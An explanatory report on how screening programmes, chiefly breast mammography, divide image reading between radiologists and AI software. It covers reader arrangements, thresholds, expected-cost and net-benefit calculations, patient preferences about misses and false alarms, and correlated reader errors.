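# Dividing Detection Work Between Clinicians and AI in Medical Screening

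## What work is being divided, and in what ways can it be divided?

Medical screening tests people without symptoms in order to find disease early. Much of it depends on images, such as breast X-rays (mammograms), retinal photographs, chest scans and video from inside the bowel. Nearly all of these images show no disease, but someone has to check every one. For most of the history of screening, that was a radiologist or another trained clinician. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now judge whether an image shows disease, alone or alongside a person, so a screening programme has to decide which images people should still read and what happens when a person and an AI system disagree. Breast screening has the largest trials of these systems, and its routine is a good example of the work involved.

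### One mammogram, from image to letter

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. Staff take two views of each breast. Two radiologists independently read the images and score each breast from 1 (negative for malignancy) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, at least two radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The other women get a letter saying their result is normal. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis.

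Other European programmes follow the same steps with local differences. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, in which the consensus conference consists of the two readers and a head radiologist, and a recalled woman may have an ultrasound, more detailed X-rays or an MRI scan. England requires double reading but lets each service choose whether a third reader or a small panel settles disagreements, a step called arbitration. According to the official English guidance, *Breast screening* (updated in March 2024), the two readings are not always independent, because the paperwork sometimes reveals the first reader's opinion to the second even when the software hides it.

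Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next invitation. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.7 of them per 1,000 Norwegian examinations, compared with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 found by screening. Not all interval cancers are reading errors. When radiologists in a Swiss programme reviewed the earlier mammograms, they saw nothing abnormal in about 69% and judged about 31% to be potential misses, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. That split depends a good deal on the method of review, especially on whether the reviewers know that a cancer later appeared.

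Reading the images is fast. In Norway, the median reading took 25 seconds and the mean 41. Assuming one minute per reading, Hovda and colleagues estimated that the country's readings in 2024 took 6.5 years of full-time work. Consensus meetings took another 2.9 years and assessing recalled women 6.2. An AI system that reads images takes over part of the reading. It can also increase or reduce the time spent on meetings and assessments, since every extra flag requires a discussion and every extra recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time.

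### Counting right and wrong answers

Larsen and colleagues' figures come to 78 cancers per 10,000 examinations, 61 found at screening and 17 afterwards. Rounding to 80, and keeping the Norwegian recall rate of 3.2%, gives this picture of 10,000 women:

| | Have the disease | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 63 (found) | 257 (false alarms) | 320 |
| Cleared | 17 (misses) | 9,663 (rightly cleared) | 9,680 |
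| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people screened who have the disease, here 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whose cases are read as suspicious, here 63 of 80, or 79%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whose cases are read as normal, here 9,663 of 9,920, or 97.4%. A miss is a diseased case read as normal, and a false alarm is a healthy case read as suspicious.

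Because the disease is rare, these percentages can mislead. Specificity is above 97%, yet only one in five recalled women has cancer. Lowering specificity by one percentage point would lead to about 99 more healthy women being recalled, while raising sensitivity by one point would find less than one more cancer. A reader who cleared every woman without looking would be right 99.2% of the time.

The table gives results for the whole programme, and a single reader's results are rather different. In Larsen and colleagues' data, the average radiologist flagged 5.8% of examinations, or 580 in 10,000. Two radiologists between them sent 880 to a consensus meeting, which reduced these to 320 recalls. In earlier Norwegian work that they cite, 23% of the cancers detected at screening had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, which would be about 14 of the 63 in the table. The reason to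 have a second reader, human or AI, is to catch cancers like these. If the Swiss proportions held in Norway, radiologists looking back at the 17 misses would find something suspicious in about five.

### From image to score, from score to decision

Most of these AI systems are neural networks, programs trained on large numbers of example images. One of the most widely studied is Transpara, from the company ScreenPoint Medical. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, describe a version trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of which showed cancers that a biopsy had confirmed or that readers had earlier missed. The software highlights suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100. The examination's overall score is the highest from any of its four views, so a region scoring 60 or above in one view is enough to give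 it the top score of 10.

A score of 10 places a mammogram in about the most suspicious tenth, because the manufacturer aims to spread examinations about equally over the ten scores. Cancer is still unlikely at that score. Of 10,000 women, about 1,000 would score 10, and even if all 80 with cancer were among them, about 920 would not have cancer.

The score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the system flags an image. Larsen and colleagues considered two thresholds for the same software. Flagging every examination that scored 10 would pick out 1,010 in 10,000, while a stricter threshold, set to match the average radiologist, would pick out 580. A lower threshold finds more disease but raises more false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026)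 describes a system used in Aberdeen that came with four preset thresholds, ranging from the highest specificity to the highest sensitivity. The study's main design used two of them at once, one to decide which images could do without a second human reader and another to send images to an extra review.

Thresholds are set in several ways. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies and found that most used the vendor's default threshold or one fixed beforehand on other data. One team chose its threshold mainly to reduce workload, so that about half of all examinations would need no human reading. Another adjusted its threshold afterwards on its own test images, which tends to make the software's performance look better than it is. A threshold that works at first may also need to be reset when equipment changes. De Vries and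 colleagues froze changes to the mammography machines during their study because earlier work suggested that new hardware or software could alter the AI's performance.

### Six ways to arrange the readers

Larsen and colleagues list 11 ways of combining one AI system with two radiologists, and Sossavi and colleagues distinguish nine configurations. Most are variants of six arrangements, which run roughly from the most human involvement to the least. For each one, it is useful to ask who can stop a wrong decision before it reaches the woman being screened, and the answer often differs between missed cancers and false alarms.

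**AI marks shown to readers.** Two radiologists still read each examination, and the software shows them marks or a score as they read. A mark has no effect unless a radiologist acts on it. The German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied shows readers less. It tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious, it shows an alert only after a radiologist has read the images as clear. The alert outlines the suspect region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Either reader can catch a missed finding or a false alarm, and the consensus meeting is a further check. The weakness is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Two readers who see the same misleading mark may well make the same error, and then the second reading adds little.

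**AI as an extra reader.** Two people read each case as before, and the software makes a third, separate reading. In Lehnen and colleagues' German study, an AI score of 10 sent the case to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it, and they did not see the AI result until then. In Aberdeen, staff saw the AI result only when it favoured recall and the ordinary double reading had not, and human arbiters then reviewed the case. The AI cannot clear anyone in this arrangement. People can overrule its false alarms, and its flags give them a second chance to catch a cancer that both readers missed. The AI reading and the extra reviews add to the existing work.

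**AI in place of one of two readers.** One radiologist reads every image, and any disagreement with the AI usually goes to another person. Either can catch a cancer that the other misses, but if both miss it, nobody else looks at the image. The number of false alarms depends on how disagreements are handled. Some of the designs that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed recall a woman whenever either the AI or the radiologist flags her, with no arbiter, so no reader can overrule a false alarm from the AI. De Vries and colleagues modelled two more cautious rules. Under one, the AI counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. Under the other, it counts only when both would clear the woman, so every possible recall still gets a second human opinion.

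**AI triage to one or two readers.** The AI's risk score determines how many radiologists read each examination. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. This takes about 11,000 human readings per 10,000 women, compared with 20,000 for double reading. About nine in ten examinations have only one reader, so if a cancer gets a low score, only that radiologist can catch it. The trial also reversed the usual default for women in the highest 1% of risk, whom radiologists recalled unless they saw an obvious false positive. This kind of triage is close to replacing a reader with AI, though one difference is that a radiologist reading alone can infer that the software ranked the image as less suspicious.

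**Autonomous clearing of low-risk images.** The AI reports the lowest-scoring images as normal without anyone reading them, and one or two radiologists read the rest. France's Institut national du cancer summarises a 2026 trial of this partly automated workflow. In the studies Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI cleared between 20% and 70% of images without a reader. Larsen and colleagues also considered a mixed version in which scores up to 5 need no reader, scores from 6 to 7.5 need one and higher scores need two, which would cut human readings by 63%. If the AI clears an image that shows a cancer, the next chance to find it is when symptoms appear or at the next screening round. Radiologists can still stop false alarms, except in designs where the AI also recalls the highest-scoring women directly.

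**AI alone.** The software reads every case, and its threshold determines who is recalled. Clinicians can still establish that a recalled woman is healthy, but only after she has gone through the worry and extra tests. No clinician reads the cases the software clears, so nobody can catch a miss. Sossavi and colleagues found four studies that used this arrangement as a technical benchmark, but left it out of their pooled analysis because it has no direct counterpart in clinical practice.

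The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* currently favour AI support for double reading and advise against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each as very low.

### What "human in the loop" covers

A human is in the loop when a person takes part in the decision on each case before it takes effect. This is true of AI marks, an extra AI reader, AI replacing one reader, and AI triage to one or two readers, so a programme that promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of them. But they protect women differently. If a woman has a cancer that the software scores low, two radiologists have a chance to see it with AI marks or an extra AI reader. With replacement or triage, only one does, and at Norwegian reading speeds that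 radiologist typically spends 25 seconds on the case. With autonomous clearing, a person takes part in the decision for only some women.

The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI use a looser definition. According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, they call for the "capability" for human intervention in every decision cycle, but describe this as often neither possible nor desirable. Because this definition requires only the ability to intervene, a system would arguably meet it if radiologists could open any image the software had cleared but never did. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these terms and the assumptions behind them.

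Supervising the system as a whole is a separate job, in which people help design the system and monitor how it runs. The ethics guidelines call this human-on-the-loop. In screening, a programme director might check each month how many images the AI has cleared, review the interval cancers, and change the threshold or switch the system off. This can prevent later misses of the same kind, but not those in result letters that have already gone out. The director may also learn of a problem late, because interval cancers surface over the two years after a Norwegian screen.

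The distinction also matters legally. Hovda and colleagues interpret the European Union's AI Act as requiring people to oversee AI decisions in health care. Based on that interpretation and the guidelines on double reading, they consider replacing one of two radiologists the most that a programme can do at present. They add that the Act's idea of oversight still needs defining and might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. This is the view of three screening researchers, and courts may interpret the Act differently.

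### Three remedies for poor detection

A programme that misses too many cancers or recalls too many healthy women can start by retraining its readers instead of buying software. Under *Breast screening*, readers in England compare their recall and detection rates with national averages every year, review their own errors and, in a few cases, go to an accredited centre for retraining.

A screening service can also keep the same people and change the procedure. The English guidance strongly advises services with high recall rates to send every potential recall to arbitration, including those on which both readers agree. This helps only with false alarms, because the arbiter doesn't see the cleared images and so cannot find cancers in them. The guidance also cites evidence that hiding the first reader's opinion from the second raises sensitivity, meaning fewer missed cancers, but lowers specificity.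 Changing an AI system's threshold is another change of procedure.

A screening program can also replace a person with a machine, or a machine with a person. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for choosing between them, which weighs each one's misses and false alarms by how serious those errors are and how common the fault is.

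## How do you calculate whether a person or a machine should do the detecting?

Sheridan and Parasuraman wrote their criterion for any task in which a person or an automatic system watches for failures, which in screening means disease. The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to measure how well receivers picked out noisy radio signals and psychologists later applied to people. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, note that the theory gives a common measure for people, machines and the two working together.

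### From four outcomes to one number

A reading can end in a find (true positive), a miss (false negative), a false alarm (false positive) or a correct clearance (true negative) (Swets, 2000).

Suppose that a fraction p of the people screened are ill, and that a reader misses a fraction m of the ill and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of the healthy. The expected value of one reading is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

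p × [(1 − m) × value of a find + m × value of a miss] + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × value of a correct clearance + f × value of a false alarm]

A perfect reader would achieve p × value of a find + (1 − p) × value of a correct clearance. Subtracting the real reader's value from the perfect reader's leaves the expected cost of the errors:

p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here M is how much worse it is to miss a case than to find it, and F is how much worse it is to recall a healthy person than to clear them. If treatment would have failed however early a reader found the cancer, M is small, even though the disease is terrible.

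The reader with the lower expected cost should do the detecting. In the usual hard case, the machine misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. The machine then wins if

M/F > (1 − p)/p × (machine's f − human's f)/(human's m − machine's m)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The machine's additional finds outweigh its additional false alarms if one miss is worse than that many false alarms. If one reader has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, that reader is better at any ratio, so there is no need to weigh misses against false alarms.

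Sheridan and Parasuraman's assumption about costs deserves more suspicion than their algebra. They assume that the costs don't depend on whether a human or a machine does the detecting, so a miss has the same cost either way. But some cancers are more harmful than others. If the software's additional finds were mostly slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, each would be worth less than the average cancer, and the formula would overstate the software's value. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest loosening the theory by letting a case count as a signal to some degree between 0 and 1, instead of classing every case as "present" or "absent". A programme could also give different kinds of cancer their own costs, if it had enough cases of each to count.

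### A worked example

The figures below are invented, but the prevalence is close to Norway's. Of 10,000 women who have mammograms, 80 have cancer. Either two radiologists read each mammogram, or a machine reads them all alone.

| | Human double reading | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 96% |
| Cancers found | 60 | 64 |
| Misses | 20 | 16 |
| False alarms | 149 | 397 |
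| Human readings | 20,000 | 0 |

The machine finds four more cancers and raises 248 more false alarms, or 62 for each additional cancer. It is the better choice only if missing a cancer does more harm than 62 false alarms.

The break-even ratio is sensitive to small changes because it depends on a difference of only four cancers. If the machine had found 62 cancers instead of 64, the ratio would have doubled to 124. Prevalence matters just as much. If only 40 of the 10,000 women had cancer and both readers kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the machine would find two more cancers and raise 249 more false alarms, so the break-even ratio would be about 125.

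Older computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious spots for American radiologists, posed the same problem in practice. According to figures in *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?*, sensitivity was 84.0% with the software and 80.4% without it, while specificity was 87.2% with it and 90.2% without. At a prevalence of 0.8%, that would be about 103 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. In *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2009) proposed a measure for comparing methods when the new one finds more cancer but also recalls more healthy women.

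The calculation so far leaves out the cost of reading. Sheridan and Parasuraman's inputs are the error rates, the prior probability of failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. Adding a reading cost extends their criterion, and this is necessary in screening because saving radiologists' time is often the reason for buying the software. The expected cost of an arrangement is then the cost of its errors plus the number of human readings multiplied by the cost per reading.

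If one reading counts as 0.01 of a false alarm, the 20,000 readings the machine saves are equivalent to 200 false alarms. Subtracting these from the 248 additional false alarms leaves 48 to weigh against four cancers, so the break-even ratio falls from 62 false alarms per cancer to 12.

The figure of 0.01 is close to the ratio in radiologists' time. The mean Norwegian reading takes 41 seconds and a recall takes about an hour, which gives about 0.011. But a false alarm also puts the woman through a journey and some frightening days, so the true figure should be lower. At 0.005, the break-even ratio is 37. Above 0.0124, the saved readings alone outweigh the additional false alarms, so the machine is the better choice even if misses are given no weight. The result depends at least as much on this figure as on the accuracy of either reader. A licence fee for the software would count against the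 machine.

### When the threshold can move

The example compares the machine and the radiologists at one operating point each, but the machine's threshold can be changed. Raising it would reduce both the false alarms and the number of cancers the machine finds. Suppose a programme raises the threshold until the machine matches the radiologists' specificity of 98.5%. If its sensitivity is then 78%, it finds about two more cancers than they do with no additional false alarms, so it is better at any cost ratio. If its sensitivity falls to 72%, it finds about two fewer and is worse at any cost ratio. The original comparison gives a break-even ratio of 62 in both cases, so it could lead a programme to reject a machine that would be better than its radiologists at a higher threshold.

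The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A very strict threshold puts the reader near the bottom left, with few finds and few false alarms. Relaxing it moves the reader up and to the right. The curve usually climbs steeply at first, as the reader flags obvious cancers, and then flattens. Radiologists also have thresholds. As the National Academies' *Saving Women's Lives* (2005) explains, those who differ in their readiness to flag will differ in both cancers found and false alarms, so one pair of percentages cannot separate a reader's skill from that reader's caution.

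The best threshold follows from the expected cost. Relaxing the threshold slightly raises sensitivity by a small amount and the false-alarm rate by another. The gain is p × M × the rise in sensitivity, and the loss is (1 − p) × F × the rise in the false-alarm rate. It pays to continue until the two are equal. On a smooth curve that flattens steadily, this happens where

slope of the ROC curve = (1 − p)/p × F/M

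With a prevalence of 0.8%, the first fraction is 124. If a miss is as bad as 62 false alarms, the best slope is 2, so each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate must raise sensitivity by at least two points. In 10,000 women, that is 99 more false alarms for 1.6 more cancers detected, or 62 per cancer. A rarer disease requires a steeper slope and a stricter threshold, while more harmful misses require a looser threshold. In the worked example, the line from the radiologists' point to the machine's also has a slope of 2.

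This setting is best for software that works alone, but *Systems with Human Monitors* shows that it is generally not best when a person checks what the software flags.

Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. The reader with the larger area is not necessarily the better choice, because the area includes performance at thresholds where a programme would recall half the population, and it gives no special weight to missed cases.

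*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) measured how steep the curve is at the threshold radiologists actually use in the Dutch programme. During ordinary reading sessions, 21 radiologists made their usual decision on each examination and also marked a point on a tablet scale running from "no suspicion" to "highest suspicion". The researchers collected 40,829 readings and followed the women for two years, so they could work out what would have happened if the radiologists had set the threshold for recall elsewhere on the scale.

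The radiologists flagged 2.26% of examinations. Flagging one percentage point more would have found 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, with about 33 false alarms for each additional cancer. Flagging one point less would have missed 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 and spared about 14 healthy women a false alarm for each additional cancer missed. Keeping the rate at 2.26% therefore makes sense for someone who thinks missing a cancer is worse than 14 false alarms but not as bad as 33.

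Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists work at a point that seems to optimise the trade-off, because it lies just past the sharpest bend in the curve. The bend shows where the returns start to fall off, but where to stop depends on the cost ratio. A programme that counted one miss as equal to 60 false alarms should flag more examinations than the Dutch do. The position of the sharpest bend also changes with the scale of the graph's axes, which has no bearing on health. The researchers themselves call the choice of recall rate a matter of policy.

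Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) ran the slope equation backwards in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*. They took the slope at the point where radiologists work and inferred how much a detection must be worth compared with a correct clearance. The inference assumes that radiologists have already chosen the best point, so it can reveal the values that current practice implies, but those values cannot be used to show that current practice is right.

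### Net benefit, the same trade-off in other units

Much of the medical literature expresses the cost ratio as a probability. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20%, he is indifferent. Four times out of five the biopsy would be needless, and one time out of five skipping it would miss a cancer, so he must regard a miss as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. In general, a threshold probability of t implies a cost ratio M/F of (1 − t)/t. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a threshold of 5% makes a miss 19 times as bad.

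This threshold probability describes a person's values, not the score at which software flags an image, although the two coincide if the score is an accurate probability of disease.

Net benefit uses the threshold probability to convert false alarms into cancers:

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people tested. The first term counts the finds, and the second deducts the false alarms at their exchange rate. Decision curve analysis plots the result over a range of threshold probabilities and compares each test with two simple policies, recalling everyone and recalling no one. For the worked example, net benefit per 10,000 women comes to:

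| Threshold probability | One miss equals | Human double reading | Machine alone | Recall everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 52.2 | 43.1 | −442 |
| 1.6% | 62 false alarms | 57.6 | 57.6 | −80 |
| 1% | 99 false alarms | 58.5 | 60.0 | −20 |

Recalling no one always has a net benefit of zero. The human and machine lines cross where one miss counts as much as 62 false alarms, which is also where their expected costs are equal. The two methods always rank readers in the same order, because net benefit equals the prevalence minus the ratio of the expected cost of errors to the cost of a miss. The cost of reading must be deducted separately here too.

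The method is useful because nobody has to settle on one ratio beforehand. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* calls the underlying gains and losses impossible to measure in most applications. If one reader has the higher line across every ratio that a reasonable person might hold, the disagreement about values doesn't matter. If the lines cross inside that range, as they may well do here, the graph shows what people still have to argue about.

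### Criteria other than expected cost

Expected cost averages over thousands of people, and Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other decision criteria. One familiar alternative is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. In its textbook form, this rule ignores prevalence, so it works badly for rare diseases. Suppose a miss is as bad as 62 false alarms. Under a policy of recalling everyone, the worst case is one false alarm per person. With the machine, the worst case is that the person has cancer, and a 20% chance of a miss is then as bad as 12.4 false alarms. The rule therefore leads to recalling everyone, which amounts to abolishing the screening test.

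A more sensible version covers only plausible cases and measures regret, meaning how much worse a programme's choice might turn out than the alternative. Suppose that the true cost ratio lies somewhere between 20 and 200, and leave out the cost of reading. If the ratio is 20, choosing the machine is worse than choosing the radiologists by the equivalent of 168 false alarms. If it is 200, choosing the radiologists is worse by the equivalent of 552. A programme that wanted to limit its largest possible regret would therefore choose the machine. But this answer depends on the ends of the range, which are easy to choose with a result in mind.

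Programmes more often use caps. A programme could reject any reader that misses more than 22% of cancers, then choose the remaining reader with the fewest false alarms. That would rule out the radiologists in the example and admit the machine. A 3% cap on recalls would do the reverse, because the radiologists recall 2.1% of women and the machine recalls 4.6%.

In practice, most limits are on recall rates. Van der Waal and colleagues report a Dutch target of less than 2.5%. British guidelines give "achievable" levels of less than 7% for a first screen and less than 3% for later ones, and European guidelines from 2006 give "desirable" levels of less than 5% and less than 3%. A cap is easy to monitor and protects the clinics that examine recalled women, but it also sets the weight of a miss relative to a false recall without stating it. A recall limit picks out one point on a given ROC curve,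 and the slope at that point implies the weight, which therefore changes whenever a better reader changes the curve. A limit that suited two radiologists might stop a programme from using software whose additional recalls found many more cancers.

### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals in London to choose between a standard and an enhanced CT colonography, a bowel scan that is followed by a colonoscopy if the result is suspicious. The enhanced scan would find one more cancer per 5,000 people, and its specificity varied from question to question. The researchers used the answers to calculate the largest drop in specificity that each participant would accept in return for finding the additional cancer.

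The median professional accepted 1,250 additional false alarms to find one more cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the largest number on offer. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 preferred the enhanced scan no matter how many false alarms it raised. For polyps, growths that may become cancer, the medians were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients.

Taken literally, the patients' willingness to accept 4,250 additional false alarms per additional cancer found leads to the odd conclusion that they should prefer to skip the scan and give everyone a colonoscopy. The standard scan in the experiment found 85% of cancers and cleared 95% of healthy people. Giving everyone a colonoscopy instead would find the remaining 15% at about 3,160 additional false alarms per cancer, assuming that colonoscopy finds them all. The researchers also told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates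 the bowel, so 4,250 additional colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found. When the researchers spelled out the harms to people who had refused to trade, about a third changed their minds. The experiment is good evidence that patients care far more about misses than about false alarms, and that this preference is stronger in patients than in professionals, but it is weaker evidence for any particular number.

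In breast screening, the number of false positives women say they would accept depends on what they are asked. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes an online choice experiment with 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is only about seven false alarms per cancer detected, though the women might have accepted more. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies for Canada's task force on preventive care. They concluded, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false positives to prevent one death from breast cancer. None of the evidence they used tested an upper limit.

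Confusing deaths prevented with cancers found distorts the calculation. If finding five more cancers prevented one death, 500 false alarms per death prevented would equal 100 per additional cancer found. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* accepted 205 additional false positives over ten years for each life saved, which is likewise not a rate per cancer found.

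People can also state a high tolerance for false positives without knowing what a false positive involves. In *Women should be fully informed of the potential benefits and harms*, Kerlikowske and Ernster (2000) criticized an American survey by Schwartz and colleagues for not describing the physical and psychological consequences of a false positive. In that survey, 63% of 479 women thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable. Findings differ on how long the distress lasts. The review of women's values cites two European studies in which women who had false positives still reported more distress three years later than women with normal results, and an American study in which the anxiety had gone within a year.

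A false alarm may also lead to a later missed cancer if it puts someone off screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites American data in which 77% of women returned after a correct normal result, compared with 67% after a false positive that led to a recommendation for biopsy. If all 248 additional false alarms in the worked example reduced attendance by the same 10 percentage points, about 25 more women would stay away. At a prevalence of 0.8%, they would have 0.2 cancers between them at the next round, a small harm compared with the benefit of finding four additional cancers.

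Quality-of-life measures suggest another way to set the ratio. On a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, Pillay and colleagues put the loss at 0.03 to 0.04 for a false positive and 0.08 for an interval cancer. A miss looks only two or three times as bad as a false positive on these figures because they measure how a person feels at the time and leave out how long it lasts and whether she survives. The German model in *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography* includes duration, with an assumed loss of 0.105 for five weeks after a positive result, or about 0.01 of a healthy year. On that assumption, the break-even ratio of 62 corresponds to 0.62 of a healthy year lost per miss. Researchers can try to estimate the loss per miss with economic models of screening.

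### Who sets the ratio?

Someone always decides how bad a missed disease is relative to a false alarm, though often without noticing. A radiologist does so by clearing a faint shadow after hesitating over it, a software company by shipping a default threshold, and a screening service by leaving that default in place.

Boone and colleagues describe clinicians and patients as the usual candidates for deciding how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Clinicians best understand the tests and their consequences, while patients undergo the tests and society pays for them. Patients seem to have the stronger claim on values because they bear the harm of both errors, but a programme should not automatically set its software to the median answer from a survey. One threshold has to serve everybody, including women who would not accept a missed cancer in exchange for any reduction in false alarms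 and those who dread a needless biopsy. Time spent on false alarms also leaves less time to care for other people, whom the surveys did not ask about.

Women interviewed for the Swedish study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* agreed that AI should be set to high sensitivity, even after the interviewers explained that this would worry more healthy women. Dutch practice implies that a miss is as bad as 14 to 33 false alarms, a much lower value than most of the stated preferences. At the Dutch values, the radiologists are the better choice in the worked example if reading is given no weight, but the machine is better if each reading counts as 0.01 of a false alarm. At the London professionals' value of 1,250, the machine would be better either way.

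## Does a person working with a machine detect more than either alone?

The calculation so far has treated radiologists and the machine as alternatives, but most programmes would use both. How much the pair improves on the better of the two alone depends on how often both miss the same cancers and on the rule for combining their results into one decision.

### Combining two opinions

If each reader misses 25% of cancers and a programme recalls a woman when either reader flags her, the programme misses only the cancers that both readers miss. If their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, this is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of cancers.

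Readers' errors are rarely independent, because some tumours are faint enough to escape almost anyone. The correlation between errors, written ρ, runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 when both readers miss exactly the same cancers. If each reader misses a fraction m, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 15.6% of cancers, two and a half times as many as with independent errors.

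The same formula works for false alarms. The table below assumes that each reader raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy women. In the last row, a third reader settles every disagreement and is right three times out of four.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
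| Recall if either flags | 6.25% | 15.6% | 9.75% | 7.4% |
| Recall only if both flag | 43.75% | 34.4% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 15.6% | 20.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Recalling a woman when either reader flags her finds the most cancer but raises the most false alarms, while recalling her only when both agree finds the least and raises the fewest. Arbitration finds more cancer than a single reader with fewer false alarms, which helps explain why so many programmes use it, but someone has to settle each disagreement. Among 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, two readers with independent errors would disagree on about 972. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would disagree on about half as many.

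When the readers' errors are correlated, a second reading also finds fewer additional cancers. Under the either-flag rule, a second reader with independent errors finds 15 more cancers in 10,000 women and adds 471 false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, both figures halve. There are still about 31 false alarms per additional cancer, and the programme still pays for all 10,000 additional readings.

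A correlation near 0.5 is realistic for two radiologists. Two independent readers who each flagged 5.8% of examinations, the Norwegian average, would together flag 11.3%. The pairs in Larsen and colleagues' data flagged 8.8%, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between their flags. A machine no more accurate than a second radiologist could therefore be a better partner if it missed different cancers from the first radiologist.

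An AI reader would probably disagree with a human reader more often than a second human would. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites two evaluations in which AI replaced one of two readers. Arbitration rose by 38% in one and by 11% in the other.

### The best threshold depends on what the person does

Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods used a model to argue against this practice. In the model, an automatic monitor alerts a person, as on a flight deck or in a power plant's control room, and the person then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alert.

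The same reasoning applies to screening. If one miss is as bad as 62 false alarms, a machine working alone should accept up to 62 false alarms for each additional cancer it detects. Suppose a radiologist checks everything the machine flags, confirming 90% of the cancers and rejecting 80% of the false alarms. Most false flags then lead only to an extra reading. If a reading is as bad as 0.01 of a false alarm, the machine should accept up to about 266 false flags for each additional cancer it flags, so its threshold should be much looser.

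The machine needs a stricter threshold if the radiologist reads every image and either reader can trigger a recall. If errors are independent and occur at the rates in the table, the radiologist would already have found three quarters of the cancers that the machine flags, but 95% of the machine's false alarms would be new. The threshold should then allow only about 16 false alarms per cancer. A vendor cannot choose the right default threshold without knowing how a clinic will arrange its readers.

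These calculations assume that the radiologist's performance stays the same, which is doubtful. A radiologist who has to dismiss 266 false flags for each additional cancer may start dismissing them faster. Sorkin and Woods found that the whole system's performance depends heavily on how the person's strategy interacts with the machine's threshold, and they recommended setting that threshold with the person's workload in mind.

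### How much of the possible gain do people achieve?

In many arrangements, a person sees the machine's opinion and decides how to use it, instead of the two opinions being combined by a fixed rule. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how well people do this, using a task simple enough for the best possible result to be calculated.

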